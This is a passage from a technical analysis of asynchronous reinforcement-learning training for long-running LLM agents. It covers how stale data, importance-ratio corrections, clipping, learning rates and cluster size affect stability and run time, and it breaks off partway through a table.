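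*RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba that also uses a limit of one by default. Once the queue holds a full batch, RollArt pauses the generators, loads the latest weights and resumes the unfinished episodes while the trainer computes the next update. It recomputes the cached results for those episodes under the new weights. The system aborts any episode whose starting version falls more than α updates behind the current one.

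The main test used 128 GPUs to train a 32-billion-parameter model on a mixture of software repair, web shopping, games and mathematics. On average, training steps were 2.05 times as fast as with a well-optimized synchronous system, 1.35 times as fast as with a simpler method that always trains on the previous round's episodes, and 1.31 times as fast as with AReaL, an asynchronous system that checks staleness only when an episode starts.

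Not all of RollArt's speedup came from asynchronous training. RollArt also sends each type of task to the GPUs that suit it best, which by itself shortened steps by a factor of 1.12 to 1.37 compared with using one type of high-end GPU. The simpler method, which did not do this, was 1.52 times faster than synchronous training. That figure is probably the better estimate of the speedup from overlapping generation and training.

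Raising α did not help much. Compared with a limit of one update, limits of up to six shortened the average step by at most a factor of 1.22. With α = 2, the model improved faster at first but took slightly longer to reach the target score. However, those steps lasted minutes. With eight-hour episodes, α = 1 would allow about 270 updates and α = 8 about 2,160, so a developer would have a much stronger reason to accept older data.

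Alibaba also used RollArt for a week-long run on more than 3,000 GPUs. The company trained a model with hundreds of billions of parameters for Qoder, its coding product, on mathematics and software engineering. Five GPUs generated episodes for every one that trained, and α was again one. The longest responses in each step were more than five times the average length, and some episodes took over forty times the average number of turns. The longest iteration took 1.5 hours. Even though training was asynchronous, the trainer spent up to 62% of an iteration waiting for enough finished episodes. If every iteration took 1.5 hours, a 90-day run would include 1,440 updates.

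A limit on age affects long episodes most. Suppose a developer mixes one-hour and eight-hour tasks and sets a low limit. The short tasks would fill the batches and trigger updates, so the system would repeatedly abort the long ones before they finished.

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) proposes a less wasteful rule. The paper separates the updates made while an episode is running from those made while it waits in the queue. The waiting time is avoidable, so the paper's system, PACE, discards episodes only when the queue is too full. It chooses them by how long they have waited and how much the policy's probabilities for their text have changed, so a long episode can stay if those probabilities have changed little. On mathematics problems, PACE matched the performance of synchronous training with 47% less GPU time, but it cannot reduce the staleness that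 an eight-hour episode builds up while it runs.

The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes another compromise. If enough of an episode is recent, the trainer uses the recent part and ignores the tokens that are too old. This avoids discarding whole episodes, but in an eight-hour task with hourly updates and an age limit of four updates, the trainer would use only about the last four hours. The policy would never learn directly from its opening decisions, including the plan that the rest of the work depends on.

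### Groups that wait for their slowest episode

GRPO brings back some of the waiting that asynchronous training removes, because no episode can be used until its whole group has finished. If a group of eight episodes starts together and the durations follow an exponential distribution with a mean of eight hours, the slowest takes about 21.7 hours on average. Episodes therefore wait an average of 13.7 hours after they finish. At one update an hour, this wait makes the data nearly 14 updates older.

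In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid the wait by running only one episode per prompt, so each episode can go to the trainer as soon as it has a score. Their method, SAO, has no other episodes of the same prompt to compare that score with, so, like PPO, it trains a second network (a value model) to predict the final score from any point in the episode. If the score is higher than the prediction, the optimizer makes the actions more probable.

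The value model has to be accurate, because there are no other attempts at the prompt to average out its errors. Hou and colleagues train it beforehand on a lot of data and update it twice for every policy update. They keep its attention layers fixed, since training those layers made it unstable. Tool outputs come between an agent's actions, and the policy doesn't control their text, so SAO skips them and compares the value prediction at the end of one action with the value prediction at the start of the next. SAO also ignores any token whose importance ratio falls outside a set range.

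The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a Python tool and, separately, on software repair. Each batch contained 128 episodes of up to 128,000 tokens, which for GRPO meant eight attempts at each of sixteen prompts. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Benchmark | GRPO with the same token filter | SAO |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
| BeyondAIME | 70.8 | 74.8 |
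| HMMT, November 2025 | 84.0 | 88.3 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 27.0 | 29.8 |

The token filter mattered at least as much as the change to single episodes. Ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, and its best valid score on AIME 2025 was 84.2. Adding the filter raised that score to 93.5. SAO outperformed filtered GRPO only after about 400 steps. The comparison is in training steps, so it doesn't show how much real time SAO saves. Its developers have also used it to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

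Value models may be harder to train on day-long tasks. The model would have to predict, from the first few actions, a result that arrives hours later, and its training signal would be delayed as long as the policy's.

*FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a method from NVIDIA, uses no value model. It makes one attempt at each prompt and compares each score with the batch average. This comparison is crude because a success on an easy problem gets as much credit as one on a hard problem. In a controlled test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, however, 128 prompts with one attempt each came within half a percentage point of 32 prompts with four attempts each.

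The method also averages the training signal within each episode, so that long failures do not outweigh short successes. Without this step, the model's responses grew until 45% hit the length limit. A 30-billion-parameter model trained stably for 1,450 updates on data about eight updates old. With eight-hour episodes, the same number of updates at L = 8 would take 60 days. The experiment used mathematics problems with a Python tool, so it is uncertain whether training would remain stable with episodes that long.

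### When quick episodes arrive first

MiniMax's *Forge Scalable Agent RL Framework and Algorithm* describes agent tasks that take anywhere from seconds to hours. If the trainer in an asynchronous run uses episodes as they finish, it begins with only short, easy tasks, but if it takes them strictly in the order they started, a single slow episode can hold up the rest. MiniMax trained its M2 models with a compromise called windowed-FIFO scheduling, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026).

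Solar Open 2 fills the queue with several batches of episodes before the first update, then sorts them by length and draws each batch from every length group. For eight-hour tasks, this initial wait would be at least eight hours, which is short compared with a 90-day run.

A lasting preference for quick results is more harmful, because the policy can learn to choose fast solutions over better ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2026) reports this in an agent that writes programs to train machine-learning models. One task was to predict which requests for free pizza on an internet forum would succeed. Under ordinary training, the agent settled on a simple logistic regression that ran in less than a second and scored 0.64, although slower programs could reach 0.65.

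Their explanation starts from the number of results that each kind of solution returns. If the policy chooses solution x with probability π(x) and running it takes Δt, then in time T the trainer receives about

n = π(x) × T / Δt

A solution that takes one hour would return eight times as many results as an equally probable one that takes eight hours, so it would have eight times the influence on the policy. Duration-aware updates correct this by multiplying each action's contribution to the gradient by its duration, which offsets the lower frequency of results from longer actions. In practice, Yang and colleagues divide the duration by the batch average to keep the updates from becoming too large.

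The method was tested with a 3-billion-parameter model on twelve machine-learning competition tasks from the website Kaggle. Training took one to three days per task on eight GPUs. With duration-aware updates, the agent found slower but better solutions such as gradient boosting, and its best solutions were on average 3.85% better than with ordinary training. Run times still fell during training, partly because many of the best programs were also fast. Separately, giving partial credit for steps such as loading the data improved the best solutions by 22%.

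The formula for n does not fit every asynchronous system. Suppose half of all episodes take one hour and half take eight, and a generator starts a new episode whenever one ends. It averages 4.5 hours per episode, so in 90 days it completes 480, with 240 of each kind. The formula predicts 1,080 short episodes and 135 long ones. In this system, weighting by duration would introduce a bias by giving the long episodes eight times as much influence as the short ones.

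Quick episodes keep their advantage when the system discards slow ones. Time limits and age limits can both do this, as can RollArt's option of starting more episodes than it needs and stopping the rest once it has enough, which made generation up to 1.62 times faster. Yang and colleagues' own training loop similarly starts extra programs and updates the model when the first 128 have finished. Weighting by duration can then help slow solutions that sometimes finish in time, but it has no effect on those that the system always stops.

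The programs in this experiment ran for seconds or minutes. With eight-hour tasks, a developer would have more reason to stop slow episodes early, and each stopped episode would waste more computing power. Letting slow episodes finish avoids the bias, but the developer must then train on data generated many updates earlier.

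## How much outdated data the learning tolerates

An asynchronous run usually learns about as well as a synchronous one when the lag is small, but it may learn more slowly or collapse when the lag is larger. In published experiments, these problems start at lags anywhere from fewer than ten updates to more than 250. Much of that range comes from differences in how the trainer corrects for the age of its data and how far each update moves the policy.

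### Why old episodes mislead the trainer

Training needs data on what happens when the current policy acts. If a coding agent used to start editing immediately but has since learned to read the tests first, an old episode shows how well certain edits worked for an agent that hadn't read the tests. The current policy is seldom in that situation, so the episode is only partly relevant.

The importance ratio partly corrects for outdated data. Applied to single tokens, it adjusts for how often the current policy would choose each action in a given situation, but not for how often it would reach that situation. Hu and colleagues show that token ratios give the exact gradient of a substitute objective, in which the current policy chooses each action and the old policy supplies everything before and after it. The possible error from this substitution grows with the square of the episode's length.

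A full correction multiplies the ratios of all n tokens that the policy wrote:

w = ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρₙ, with ρᵢ = π(aᵢ | hᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | hᵢ)

Here π is the current policy, μ is the policy that generated the episode, aᵢ is a token and hᵢ is everything before it. An episode that π is twice as likely as μ to produce gets twice the weight. With this weighting, the average over enough episodes gives the right gradient.

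The difficulty is that small differences multiply. If the current policy gives every token a probability 0.1% higher than the old one did, w is 1.1 after 100 tokens, 2.7 after 1,000 and about 22,000 after 10,000. Real ratios fall on both sides of 1 and partly cancel, but w still spreads out as episodes get longer, and a few episodes end up with most of the weight. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, measure this with the effective sample size:

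ESS = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Ten episodes of equal weight have an effective sample size of 10. If one has a weight of 91 and the other nine each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is 1.2.

The table assumes that the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.01, so a typical token's probability has changed by about 1%. The standard deviation of log w is then 0.01 × √n.

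| Tokens written | Factor for one standard deviation of w | Effective episodes in a batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 | about 900 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | about 370 |
| 100,000 | 24 | about 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 22,000 | about 1 |

With episodes a million tokens long, a single episode would determine nearly the whole update. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the effective sample size fell shortly before training runs collapsed.

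### Token ratios, sequence ratios and caps

Most trainers accept some bias to get steadier updates. GRPO weights each token by its own ratio, which avoids the product but doesn't correct the mismatch in situations. Another option is the geometric mean, the nth root of w, which stays at 1.001 in the first example however long the episode is. Trainers also truncate extreme ratios to a maximum, or mask the affected tokens or episodes, which removes them from the update.

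*Is Frontier Asynchronous RL Solved?*, an online survey of these methods, found that laboratories disagree about which to use. MiniMax M2.5 and Laguna-M.1 truncate, while GLM-5, Ring 1T, INTELLECT-3 and Nemotron 3 Super mask. DeepSeek-V3.2 masks whole episodes, but only those that scored badly and have drifted too far. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a set of open models, caps the ratio at 2.0 and drops any episode that contains a token more than five updates old.

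The survey also tested three common variants at a lag of twelve updates, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on school arithmetic and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on harder mathematics. Every method eventually collapsed, and well-chosen thresholds only delayed it. Truncated sequence ratios lasted longer than token ratios.

Batch size may explain why. In a simple simulation, a policy chose up to 1,024 bits in a row and succeeded if enough of them were ones. With small batches, the untruncated sequence ratio did worst because its variance was high. It overtook the truncated versions at about 128 episodes per batch, and with large batches it matched synchronous training even at very long lags. Token ratios got worse as the lag rose, whatever the batch size. Larger batches also helped in a test with a language model, where truncated sequence ratios collapsed at a batch size of 32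 but matched synchronous training at 64.

This gives a developer with many chips another use for large batches. However, the batch size at which sequence ratios perform better rises with episode length, and the table above suggests the rise could be very steep.

Huang and colleagues keep the sequence ratio, truncated at 8, and slow the trainer down when the ratios become unreliable:

learning rate = normal rate × √(ESS / ESS on fresh data)

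The VCPO method halves the learning rate when the effective sample size falls to a quarter of its usual value. It also compares each episode against a score chosen to minimize the variance of the gradient.

| Task | Lag | Accuracy, synchronous | Accuracy, VCPO | GPU-hours, synchronous | GPU-hours, VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles (Countdown) | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143 | 90 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134 | 93 |
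| AIME 2025, with tools | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420 | 169 |

The method stayed stable at a lag of 128 in a separate stress test, but the researchers chose a lag of only two for the tool-use task because its episodes were longer and the tool calls often put the model in unfamiliar situations. Those episodes had at most 12,000 tokens and five tool calls.

In methods with a value model, old data also bias that model's predictions. *BRACE* applies the ratios only to a limited stretch of tokens and relies on the episode's actual score after that. This kept training stable for a document-search agent at a lag of 50 updates, one of the largest tested on agents.

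### What clipping throws away

GRPO's clipping, which usually limits the importance ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2, also works poorly with old data, because tokens whose ratios pass these limits stop contributing to the update. This rarely happens with fresh data, but with old data many ratios are already outside the limits before the trainer starts.

In *Prosperity Before Collapse*, Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured how much outdated data harms learning by storing each batch of answers and training on it at least 256 updates later. They used six models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. With plain GRPO, the largest model averaged 47.0 on eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 51.6 when the data were fresh. A 4-billion-parameter model's average dropped from 50.7 to 40.1.

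Without clipping, the models at first learned much faster, sometimes as fast as on fresh data, but then they collapsed. The old answers therefore still contained most of the information the policy needed, and clipping was preventing the policy from learning from it. In the 32-billion-parameter model, clipping removed only 1.22% of tokens, compared with 0.05% on fresh data, but these included many of the tokens the policy was least certain about, such as "First", "Thus" and "verify", which begin or connect steps in an argument.

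Their alternative, M2PO, removes the tokens with the most extreme ratios until the average squared logarithm of the ratio is at most 0.04. This cut the share of removed tokens to 0.06%. At the same lag, the two models scored 52.6 and 51.3, slightly above their results with plain GRPO on fresh data. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) similarly recovered fast early learning by widening the limits to 0 and 5. It traced later collapses to tokens in failed answers that the current policy had already made much less likely, and to the text that followed those tokens.

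M2PO did less well when Li and colleagues, the ByteDance team behind PACE, compared it with their own method. It averaged 38.8% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 36.3% for uncorrected asynchronous training and 41.1% for synchronous training. M2PO thus recovered about half of the loss from asynchronous training, even though the lag was much smaller than 256. The models, batches and learning rates differed between the studies, so the result at 256 may depend on its particular setup.

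Clipping also combines two jobs that can use different policies. The ratio corrects for the data having come from an older policy, and the limits restrict how far one update can move the current policy. *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2021) separated the two jobs, using the old policy that produced the data for the correction and a recent policy as the reference for the limits. In tests with artificially delayed data, this method maintained its performance until the data were very stale. Using the recent policy for both jobs made training unstable after even a short delay, while using the old policy for both slowed learning unnecessarily when the delay was short.

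Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, do without importance ratios between old and current policies. They define an adjusted reward for each answer:

adjusted reward = reward − β × log(π / π_ref)

In this formula, π and π_ref are the probabilities of the whole answer under the current policy and a reference policy, and β sets how strongly the method penalizes moving away from the reference. With this penalty, every answer to a prompt has the same adjusted reward under the best policy. The trainer can check this on answers from any policy, so it updates the weights to make the adjusted rewards in each group more equal. The method's accuracy on mathematics problems held steady as the number of updates between collections rose from 8 to 128, while GRPO's declined. The reference also needs updating, since periodically replacing it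 with the current policy gave an average score of 46.6, compared with 33.0 for a fixed reference.

### Slower learning with older data

Li and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with different limits, k, on how many updates old an answer could be. Over the first 400 steps, the model learned more slowly at larger values of k, and most slowly at k = 8. With eight-hour episodes, a shorter queue would probably help little, because most of the lag would build up while the episodes ran.

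Staleness reduced performance more when the model used a code interpreter over several turns. The table gives each method's best average on the six benchmarks within 300 steps.

| Method | Single answers, 8-billion-parameter model | Tool use, 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1% | 45.1% |
| Asynchronous, unfiltered | 36.3% | 29.2% |
| M2PO | 38.8% | 39.1% |
| PACE, ranking episodes by age | 39.2% | 45.8% |
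| PACE, ranking by age and policy change | 41.3% | 47.9% |

The unfiltered run lost 4.7 points on single answers and 15.8 with tools. The models also differed, so turns and tools may not account for the whole gap, but the larger loss is a reason for caution about long agent tasks. A run that learns less per step can still learn more per hour if its steps are short enough. In one timing test, an asynchronous step took 26 seconds and a synchronous one took 97, so an asynchronous run could need more than three times as many steps and still finish earlier.

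### The learning rate and the point of collapse

A lag of eight updates can correspond to a small or a large change in the policy, because the size of an update depends on the learning rate. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both the lag and the learning rate. They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems, using GRPO without extra correction for staleness. The generators received new weights every S updates, so the lag rose from zero to S − 1 and then returned to zero. The table shows the number of updates before each run collapsed. These numbers were the same for both models.

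| Learning rate | S = 8 | S = 16 | S = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 0.0000005 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 0.0000002 | stable | 160 | 160 |
| 0.0000001 | stable | stable | 320 |

Runs were stable when the product of S and the learning rate was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and collapsed when it was at least 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. The time of collapse depended only on the learning rate, with every failing run collapsing when its cumulative learning rate reached 32 × 10⁻⁶. *Two Clocks* found a similar pattern when counting episodes instead.

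The team can identify a collapse only when the generators receive new weights, so the counts are approximate. The team also ran most settings only once, though three repeats of the 3-billion-parameter model at S = 32 gave the same counts. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model at S = 16 lasted twice as long before collapsing at the three higher learning rates and was stable at the lowest. The limit therefore has to be measured again for each model.

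Lowering the learning rate can prevent a collapse or only postpone it. At S = 32, a run with a rate of 0.0000001 failed after 320 updates, while runs with four slightly lower rates continued for about 1,400 updates without failing. At one update per hour, 320 updates take more than 13 days, and the scores may rise for much of that time.

The direction of the gradients might give some warning of collapse. *GAC* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model at lags of 0, 8, 16 and 32 and found that training became less stable as the lag rose. Successive gradients had nearly unrelated directions in synchronous training but increasingly similar ones with old data. Song and colleagues saw the same similarity in runs with high learning rates. Near the boundary, however, it appeared only shortly before the collapse.

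### Counting updates or measuring distance

If stability depends on the product of lag and learning rate, extra updates during an episode do not let the policy move further. Let c be the largest safe product of average lag and learning rate, and L the number of updates per episode. The learning rate can be at most c / L, and a run holds L × T / t updates, so

sum of all learning rates ≤ (c / L) × (L × T / t) = c × T / t

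If making eight times as many updates requires steps an eighth as large, the number of episode durations in the run still limits the total movement. Asynchronous training then keeps the chips busy and smooths the updates, but does little to relax the limit set by serial time.

Song and colleagues' largest stable product of average lag and learning rate was about 1.2 millionths, from a lag of 15.5 updates and a rate of 0.00000008. A 90-day run of eight-hour episodes lasts 270 episode durations, so at that product the learning rates of all its updates could add up to about 0.00033. Tencent's mathematics run with 128 prompts per update would fit within that total, because it needed 120 updates at a rate of one millionth, which add up to 0.00012. A long run by Hu and colleagues had 6,000 updates at a rate of up to one millionth, which add up to as much as 0.006, or 18 times the total allowed.

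These comparisons are rough, because the same learning rate can change two models by very different amounts. Correcting for outdated data also raises the limit. Hu and colleagues trained at a lag of about four, so their product of lag and learning rate was up to four millionths, more than three times the stable value in the Llama experiments. Their model's accuracy on two AIME competitions rose from 21.7% to 33.7%. Even so, 6,000 updates at a lag of four take 1,500 episode durations, or 500 days with eight-hour episodes.

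A more direct measure compares what the old and new policies would do. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes the number of updates as "only a coarse systems label" and uses the logarithm of the importance ratio instead. It allows smaller changes for tokens with a large mismatch than for tokens that are nearly up to date. Hu and colleagues compute a distance between the two policies' probabilities for each token, average it over the episode and drop the episode if the average is too high. PACE's check on how much the policy has changed improved its results by about two points on both single answers and tool use.

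Generators and trainers can also behave differently when the lag is zero, because they run different software. In models that send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, the two can choose different parts. According to the survey of correction methods, about 10% of these choices differ even when the weights are identical. This mismatch adds to the one from staleness, so a system with a low lag may have less room for further lag than its update count suggests.

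A minority of outdated tokens can harm learning even when most tokens are consistent with the current policy. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) increased the number of updates made from each batch from 4 to 16. Average accuracy fell for all three algorithms compared, although the paper's test still accepted 80–95% of tokens as consistent with the current policy at 16 updates.

*DORA* reports almost no harm from staleness, but its evidence covers only the quality of the answers. Answers from the current policy were correct 58.9% of the time, compared with 55.6% for answers one update old. The gap disappeared when the researchers compared problems of equal difficulty, because hard problems take longer and are more likely to be overtaken by an update. The policy improved by only 0.113% per step, so data three updates old should be at most 0.34% worse. Training can still collapse on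 good answers if the method mishandles the ratios between the current and older policies' probabilities.

### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies avoid token probabilities altogether. The trainer makes N copies of the policy, adds a different set of small random changes to the weights of each copy, and runs every copy on a set of tasks. It then moves the policy towards the changes that scored well:

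new weights = old weights + (α / N) × (Z₁ε₁ + … + Z_Nε_N)

Here εᵢ is the set of random changes in copy i, Zᵢ is its score relative to the other copies, and α is the step size. If a score arrives late, the trainer applies the old changes to the current weights. The update does not multiply a ratio over the length of an episode.

In *Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks*, Hoy, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent has at most 15 turns to find and buy a product. Each of the 200 updates used 16 copies of the model, and each copy attempted 16 tasks. For comparison, they ran GRPO for 100 updates with truncated token ratios. The table shows success on 128 test tasks.

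| Age of the data | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 72.7% | 77.3% |
| At most 1 update | 71.9% | 82.8% |
| All 4 updates old | 71.1% | 82.0% |
| All 8 updates old | 76.6% | 71.9% |
| Half fresh, the rest up to 128 updates old | 66.4% | not tested |
| Staircase, rising to 128 updates | 68.8% | not tested |

Each figure comes from one run, and with 128 tasks the standard error is about four points. Most of the differences between the evolution-strategy runs could be due to chance. GRPO's ten-point drop between lags of four and eight is less likely to be, though that result also needs to be replicated.

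The learning tolerates outdated data partly because each update is small. An update changes a typical weight by about α / √N, which is 0.00019 with the study's settings. Successive updates point in largely unrelated directions, so after k updates the total change is about 0.00019 × √k. It takes 64 updates to reach 0.0015, the size of the random changes in the copies. At a lag of eight, the policy is still well within the region that the old copies explored.

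With a learning rate of one millionth, GRPO moves each weight far less per update, but in directions chosen to change behaviour. Distance between weights is therefore a poor way to compare the two methods.

In the staircase test, every update after the first used scores from an older policy, and the lag rose in stages from 1 to 128 updates. From update 129 onwards, the trainer used only scores from policies 128 updates old. Under this schedule, the longest chain of evaluations that each depended on the previous one had seven links. With eight-hour episodes and enough hardware, seven successive evaluations would take 56 hours, while 200 synchronous updates would take 67 days. This extrapolates from one run on short tasks, but it suggests that the agent could learn most of what it needed on WebShop from very few successive rounds of feedback.

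Evolution strategies also have drawbacks. The best GRPO run was more successful than any of these evolution strategies runs, and GRPO left the model's other abilities nearly intact. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the original model scored 80.2%. Its score fell to 76.0% after training with synchronous evolution strategies, and to 66.7% after the run with data up to 128 updates old.

### The lags that long episodes would need

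The lag that a developer needs follows from the desired number of updates, because L = K × t / T. For a 90-day run:

| Episode duration | Lag for 1,000 updates | Lag for 5,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 8 hours | 3.7 | 19 |
| 24 hours | 11 | 56 |
| 1 week | 78 | 389 |

Most of these lags, counted in updates, are within the range that researchers have tested. Zheng and colleagues trained their largest model for about 4,000 updates at a lag of 256 updates, so the run spanned about 16 episode durations. If the same were possible with eight-hour episodes, the run would take a little over five days.

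Developers have been much more cautious with agents. RollArt's default limit is one update, and the limit in *K2-Horizon* is five. With eight-hour episodes, those limits would allow 270 and 1,350 updates in 90 days. Zheng and colleagues cite software-repair runs that take more than 100 minutes as a reason to tolerate old data, but they tested their method on mathematics and programming-contest problems, with at most about 16,000 tokens of context for the mathematics. Hoy and colleagues' shopping agents could write at most 15,360 tokens per episode.

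A million-token episode is 83 times as long as the longest in Huang and colleagues' tool-use experiment. If token ratios vary independently, the changes per token would have to be about nine times smaller to keep the spread of the sequence ratio the same. To keep even a lag of two, the developer might have to cut the learning rate by a factor of nine, and the policy would make correspondingly less progress per update. Using token ratios instead of the sequence ratio avoids this growth in variance, but their bias can increase with episode length.

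A developer would need long trials to find out which corrections work at that scale. When Hu and colleagues masked single tokens instead of whole episodes, training did not collapse until around update 1,200. Without any masking, accuracy stopped improving after about 4,000 updates. At one update an hour, the collapse would take about 50 days to appear and the plateau more than five months.

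## When time, not computing power, is the binding limit

A developer planning a run needs to know whether more chips would finish it sooner. With B episodes per update, the run needs K_min × (1 + B_crit / B) updates. If the trainer makes L updates during one episode, the updates come t / L apart, and if M episodes run at once, each update gets B = M / L of them. Multiplying the number of updates by the time between them gives the duration of the run:

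T = t × K_min × (1/L + B_crit / M)

The first term, t × K_min / L, is serial time, and it stays the same however many chips the developer buys. The second term, t × K_min × B_crit / M, is the time the hardware needs to work through the minimum number of episodes, and it halves when M doubles. The two terms are equal when

M = L × B_crit

At this crossover, doubling the hardware shortens the run by a quarter, and no amount of hardware can shorten it by more than half. Doubling the hardware nearly halves the run when far fewer episodes are running at once, and makes almost no difference when there are far more.

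The table uses the same invented values as before: eight-hour episodes, K_min = 200 and B_crit = 2,000.

| Episodes running at once | Duration with L = 1 | Duration with L = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 days | 142 days |
| 2,000 | 133 days | 75 days |
| 10,000 | 80 days | 22 days |
| 16,000 | 75 days | 17 days |
| 100,000 | 68 days | 10 days |
| 1,000,000 | 67 days | 8 days |

The crossover is at 2,000 episodes with L = 1 and at 16,000 with L = 8. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 episodes saves 12 days in both columns, which is 15% of the synchronous run but more than half of the asynchronous one.

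The formula assumes that M episodes are always running and that they all take equally long. It also assumes that computing an update takes negligible time and that K_min and B_crit do not change with L.

The assumption about K_min is the weakest, because stale data can make each update less useful. At L = 8, K_min could rise sevenfold before the asynchronous run became slower than the synchronous one if 100,000 episodes ran at once, but only 3.7-fold if 10,000 did. If stale data forced the developer to take steps an eighth as large, K_min might rise about eightfold and most of the advantage would disappear.

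Published batch-size experiments have mostly been limited by hardware. The fastest run by Li and colleagues at Tencent made 15 updates in 8.4 hours, or one every 34 minutes. At 50 tokens a second, generating 15 maximum-length answers one after another would take about 80 minutes, a sixth of the run. More GPUs could have shared the rest of the work.

### Why longer episodes do not move the crossover

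The crossover formula does not contain t. If an episode that lasts twice as long also uses twice as much computing power in total, a cluster can still run the same number of episodes at once. With M = 10,000, a 90-day synchronous run completes 270 rounds and 2.7 million episodes if each episode lasts eight hours, or 135 rounds and 1.35 million episodes if each lasts sixteen. Both terms of the run-time formula double, so the 80-day run in the table becomes a 160-day run.

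Serial time can therefore limit a run with short episodes too, but the limit is easy to overlook. With ten-minute episodes and the same constants, the floor is 33 hours, which few developers would mind, whereas a floor of 67 days takes up most of a 90-day run.

Adding hardware saves less time when episodes mostly wait for their tools. Suppose the hardware can generate text for 10,000 episodes at once. If the agents write all the time, M is 10,000, and doubling the hardware shortens the synchronous run from 80 to 73 days. If they write for a tenth of the time and wait for the rest, the same hardware can handle about 100,000 episodes, and doubling it saves less than a day. To handle that many, the system has to move the cached results of waiting episodes out of the chips' memory and bring them back when the tool finishes. The tools must also use little computing power. If an agent is waiting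 for a model to train on other GPUs, those GPUs count towards the computing power the episode uses.

Episodes with more waiting and fewer actions should also have a lower B_crit, which again makes serial time more likely to be the limit.

### How many episodes a large cluster can run

The hardware benchmark AA-AgentPerf provides a starting point for estimating M. It replays recorded coding sessions of up to 200 turns and adds simultaneous agents until the system misses a speed target (Artificial Analysis, *First results from AA-AgentPerf*, 2026). NVIDIA reports that its GB300 chip served 57.5 agents at once at 30 tokens a second, while the older H200 served 1.4. Artificial Analysis's announcement lists the slowest target as 20 tokens a second, which would make an episode with the same number of tokens take 50% longer. The model was DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has roughly 1.6 trillion parameters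 and uses 49 billion for each token, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*.

Epoch AI measures data centres by how many H100 chips would provide the same computing power. Its timeline puts Meta's Prometheus site at about one million H100-equivalents from October 2026 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene at the same level from November. A GB300 does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100, so a site of this size would be equivalent to about 400,000 GB300s. With 57.5 agents on each GB300, it could run 23 million episodes at once.

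The sites' electricity use gives a similar figure. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that Abilene had 824 megawatts available for computing equipment in November. NVIDIA's result is 61,400 agents per megawatt, counting only the power the accelerators draw. If half of that power went to accelerators of this kind, Abilene could run about 25 million agents.

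The figure of 23 million is far too high for hours-long episodes. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* gives an average input of about 27,000 tokens and tool delays of at most five seconds. An agent that writes for eight hours at 30 tokens a second produces 864,000 tokens. If it keeps all of them in context, its context averages 432,000 tokens over the episode, sixteen times the benchmark's average, so each episode needs a much larger cache.

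Memory is already a constraint at shorter lengths. SemiAnalysis found that the H200 could serve DeepSeek V4 to a few users at a competitive cost but lacked the memory to serve many. Moving the caches to ordinary memory caused unreasonable delays as the number of users grew.

The next table reduces the estimate step by step.

| Assumption | Episodes running at once |
|---|---|
| 400,000 GB300s with 57.5 agents each | 23 million |
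| Half of the chips compute updates | 11.5 million |
| Contexts sixteen times as long, with capacity falling in proportion | 720,000 |
| A model three times as expensive to run | 240,000 |
| The run gets a tenth of the site | 24,000 |

These reductions are deliberately large. In the real coding sessions that SemiAnalysis replays, the median input is 88,000 tokens, and only 1% of inputs exceed 675,000. A developer can also keep the context short by having the agent summarize its earlier work. The allowance for a more expensive model is a guess, since the leading laboratories don't publish their models' sizes. The open model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX*.

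A developer with several sites could run more episodes than one site allows, because the chips that generate episodes need not be near the chips that train the model. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, reports that SpaceXAI will soon have 1.44 million GPUs in operation. A site full of older chips would run far fewer episodes. A million H200s would serve only 1.4 million agents before the reductions, although better software might raise that number.

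### Which side of the crossover the cluster falls on

The answer depends on B_crit, which nobody has measured for hours-long episodes, so the table shows what share of the run's duration would be serial time for three values. The first, 2,000, is invented. The second, 16,384, is Tencent's measurement for mathematics answers of up to about 16,000 tokens. The third, 885,000, extrapolates Tencent's value to 864,000-token episodes by assuming that B_crit grows in proportion to length. Serial time is the larger term wherever its share is above 50%.

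| B_crit | L | 24,000 episodes at once | 240,000 at once | 11.5 million at once |
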